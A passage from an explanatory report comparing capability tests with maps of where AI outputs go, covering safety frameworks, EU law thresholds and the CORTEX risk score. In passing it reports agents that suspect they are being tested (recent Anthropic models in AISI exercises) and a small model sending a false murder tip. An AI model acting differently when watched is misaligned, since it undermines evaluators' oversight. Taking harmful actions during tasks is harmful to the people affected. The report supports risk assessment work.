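Both companies also consider what rivals have released. This follows the idea of marginal risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. A release adds little risk if people can already get the same help elsewhere. But if every company uses its rivals as the baseline, each can justify a small increase in risk while the total keeps growing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry.

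Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The study measured written commitments, so a company may do more or less in practice. Still, a company whose framework focuses mainly on whether a model could help with weapons and cyberattacks would probably miss a share button that exposes private chats.

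Anthropic has moved partly away from rules based on fixed thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy set the safeguards required at each level of capability, and committed the company to pause if they were not ready in time. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and added regular reports that estimate risk across all its deployed models. The policy still contains capability thresholds, but the reports can also cover how people use the models.

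### What triggers a legal duty

The EU's AI Act uses computing power to identify the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes reach. The European Commission can designate a model below the computing threshold as having systemic risk, partly because of its reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

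In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that the computing threshold can pick out the wrong systems. It may cover a very large model that few organisations depend on and miss a smaller one built into critical infrastructure. They also object that the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, although much weaker ones can discriminate or spread false claims on a large scale.

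Hacker and colleagues prefer the EU's Digital Services Act, which starts from reach. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Google Search and X both exceed that threshold, so their operators must assess risks that include illegal content, damage to fundamental rights and harm to elections. Hacker and colleagues call Grok's production of intimate images on X a nearly perfect example of a risk created by combining a model with a platform.

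Neither threshold would cover Rotterdam's fraud model, which needed little computing power and scored welfare recipients in only one city. The AI Act instead covers such systems by their purpose. Its high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk and either performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. Rotterdam's defence that its model only helped to select people resembles this exemption.

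But the exemption is never available if the system profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as someone's economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A score based on a welfare recipient's age, relationships and money problems would almost certainly count as profiling, so the city could not avoid the high-risk rules by keeping the score internal or having an official make the final decision.

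An organisation that publishes, in the ordinary sense, AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest has a different duty. It must disclose that AI generated the text, unless the text has both undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exemption makes sense if the editor checks the facts, but the rule can't guarantee a good check. A European news site could publish an article like those by the invented scholar Dr Godsin without a label if an editor had reviewed it and missed the deception.

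The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and its labelling duty since August 2026. The amendments that introduced the ban on nudification tools also postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties that cover a large chatbot therefore take effect earlier than those that cover a private welfare score.

Guidance for public bodies often treats public-facing uses of AI as riskier than internal ones. The Canadian government has told its departments that a chatbot for the public is a higher-risk use of generative AI than writing an email to invite colleagues to a team event. But it also counts summarising a client's information as higher-risk. Only one official might read that summary, but a mistake in it could affect a decision about the client.

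### CORTEX and its exposure term

Some researchers have tried to combine capability, context and exposure in one number. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose a score from 0 to 1 for 29 types of AI failure, based on more than 1,200 incidents in a public database. The score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

U combines likelihood L and impact I, each rated from 0 to 5. In the published scores, U = 1 − e^(−3LI/25), so U rises quickly at first and then levels off as LI increases. For discriminatory results from a public chatbot, L and I are both 5. The other terms describe the setting, regulation, technical weaknesses, exposure and the risk left after safeguards.

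| Term | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| U: likelihood and impact | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.3325 |
| C: sensitivity of the setting | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.1050 |
| G: level of regulation | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| T: technical weaknesses | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.0600 |
| E: environmental exposure | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.0700 |
| R: risk left after safeguards | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.0900 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.7700 |

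CORTEX gives exposure a weight of 0.10 in its total risk score. The default exposure value is 0.70 for a public chatbot and 0.60 for an experimental model confined to a company's own test environment, so the difference changes the total by only 0.01. The full range of default exposure values, from 0.6 to 0.9, can change it by no more than 0.03, while the band CORTEX classes as high risk runs from 0.70 to 0.84. By contrast, the hypothetical publisher and private sorter compared earlier differed 10,000-fold in the number of people exposed to each error.

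Exposure has so little effect partly because CORTEX adds the terms, whereas the formula for expected harm multiplies them. If nobody could encounter the chatbot's outputs, E would be zero, but discriminatory results would still score 0.70 and remain in the high-risk class. A failure with a likelihood of zero still scores 0.438. An organisation can choose different weights, but a harmless system will still score above zero as long as the other terms have some weight.

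The exposure term also combines several factors. Muhammad and colleagues raise it both for systems open to the public and for sensitive areas such as health care and policing. A recruitment tool therefore gets 0.80, more than a public chatbot, although far fewer people may see its outputs. The higher value is reasonable because a recruiter can turn someone down for a job, but an assessor can't work out from a single number whether to restrict the audience or give applicants a way to appeal. The number also doesn't record who receives an output, what they do with it, or how quickly its audience could grow. Grok's public replies and its private app would probably get the same value, since anyone could use either.

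Exposure influences CORTEX's impact rating, which considers whether a system is public or private. It also affects the likelihood rating, less helpfully, because CORTEX estimates likelihood from how often each type of failure appears in the incident database, and people can report only the failures they notice. Thousands of strangers saw Grok's images within days, while journalists needed years to obtain Rotterdam's model. Abuse of feedback loops gets a likelihood of zero because only three incidents fell into that group. But a bank whose high interest rates cause the defaults it predicts would see only accurate forecasts in its records, so it would have no failure to report.

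### The eight cases compared

The table gives the main kind of harm in each case, though several cases involve more than one. "Capability test" here includes tests of accuracy as well as tests for dangerous abilities.

| Case | Main kind of harm | What a capability test would have shown | What a map of exposure pathways would have shown | Safeguard that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels on named people | Grows with the audience; also through a decision | Confusion between similar names; invented accusations | Lenders and searchers receive the labels | Check identity and sources before showing a claim; correct errors quickly |
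| Welfare-fraud scores | Through a decision | Modest accuracy; higher scores for some groups | A high score can lead to a home visit | Test error rates by group; tell people and let them appeal |
| Rankings and forecasts | Grows with the audience | Good accuracy, even if the output caused the result | Clicks and decisions return as data | Vary some results at random |
| AI Overviews | Grows with the audience; also through a reader's decision | About 91% accuracy on short factual questions | Billions of users; few open the sources | Hold back risky answers; watch how often Overviews appear |
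| Grok's images | Grows with the audience | Image editing similar to competitors' | Pictures appear under the victim's own post | Refuse such edits in every channel |
| AI-written propaganda | Grows with the audience; sometimes through one recipient | Fluent and persuasive text | Large accounts and news sites provide the readers | Remove fake accounts; verify authors |
| Private chatbot conversations | Through one recipient; leaks grow with the audience | Bad replies in some long conversations | No bystander; shared chats can reach search engines | Improve replies to people in distress; keep shared chats out of search |
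| Unreleased models and agents | Through one recipient or an agent's own action | Strong cyber abilities | Stolen weights, training data and internet tools can reach outsiders | Secure the weights; permit only listed actions |

Capability tests would have been least useful for Grok, because its competitors could produce similar pictures. A test of what Grok refused would have distinguished it from them, but would not have shown where its pictures appeared. A capability threshold would also have missed Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that sent the false murder tip.

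Capability tests can also mislead when an agent suspects it is being tested, as the newest Anthropic models often did in AISI's simulated exercises. A map of the agent's tools avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. If software outside the model blocks every connection to the internet, the model can't post there, however it behaves.

A map of exposure pathways fails when the assessor doesn't know about one of them, such as the internet connection Anthropic overlooked in some of its tests. Companies can also leave out an awkward system, as X did when it omitted Grok from its risk reports.

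Assessors can't tell how often a model is wrong from where its outputs go, even if they know everywhere those outputs go. Amsterdam knew exactly where Smart Check's outputs would go, but it still needed a pilot to discover that the city's correction had reversed the model's bias.

### Which check to do first

It makes sense to start with the check that is more likely to rule out the harm. For help with a weapon, that is usually the capability test. If the model can't give useful help, the assessor can stop there. Mapping exposure can rarely rule out the harm from a capable model, because one customer, employee or thief with access may be enough to cause it.

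Capability tests can't rule out harm from ordinary errors, because every model makes some. An exposure map occasionally can, if the outputs reach nobody, no one acts on them, and neither of these things will change. More often, it shows which errors deserve testing. In Rotterdam, it would have directed attention to people who faced needless investigations, even if they kept their benefits. For Overviews, it would have given a reason to test whether health answers leave out something a patient needs. Questions with one short answer can't reveal such omissions.

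Mapping where outputs go also takes little time for a system with one known purpose. An assessor could have traced a TransUnion alert to a car dealer, or a shared ChatGPT conversation to a search engine, in an afternoon. A general-purpose model is much harder to map because customers can connect it to thousands of products. The developer can still map its own channels, and each customer can map the product it builds.

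Agents need checks of both capability and exposure, because a tool changes what a model can do as well as whom it can reach. A model without an internet connection may be able to explain how to attack a website, and with a connection it may be able to carry out the attack. Testing the model without its tools would miss this added ability, and listing the tools would not show how skilfully the model can use them.

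The assessor also has to decide when to repeat each check. Google DeepMind's framework requires a new capability assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier case for accepting its risk. A sharp increase in the audience of an unchanged model does not meet that condition, although the company also monitors models after release. Changes in exposure should trigger a new assessment too, such as a sharp rise in the share of searches that show an Overview, a new share button on a chatbot, or permission for an agent to send messages.
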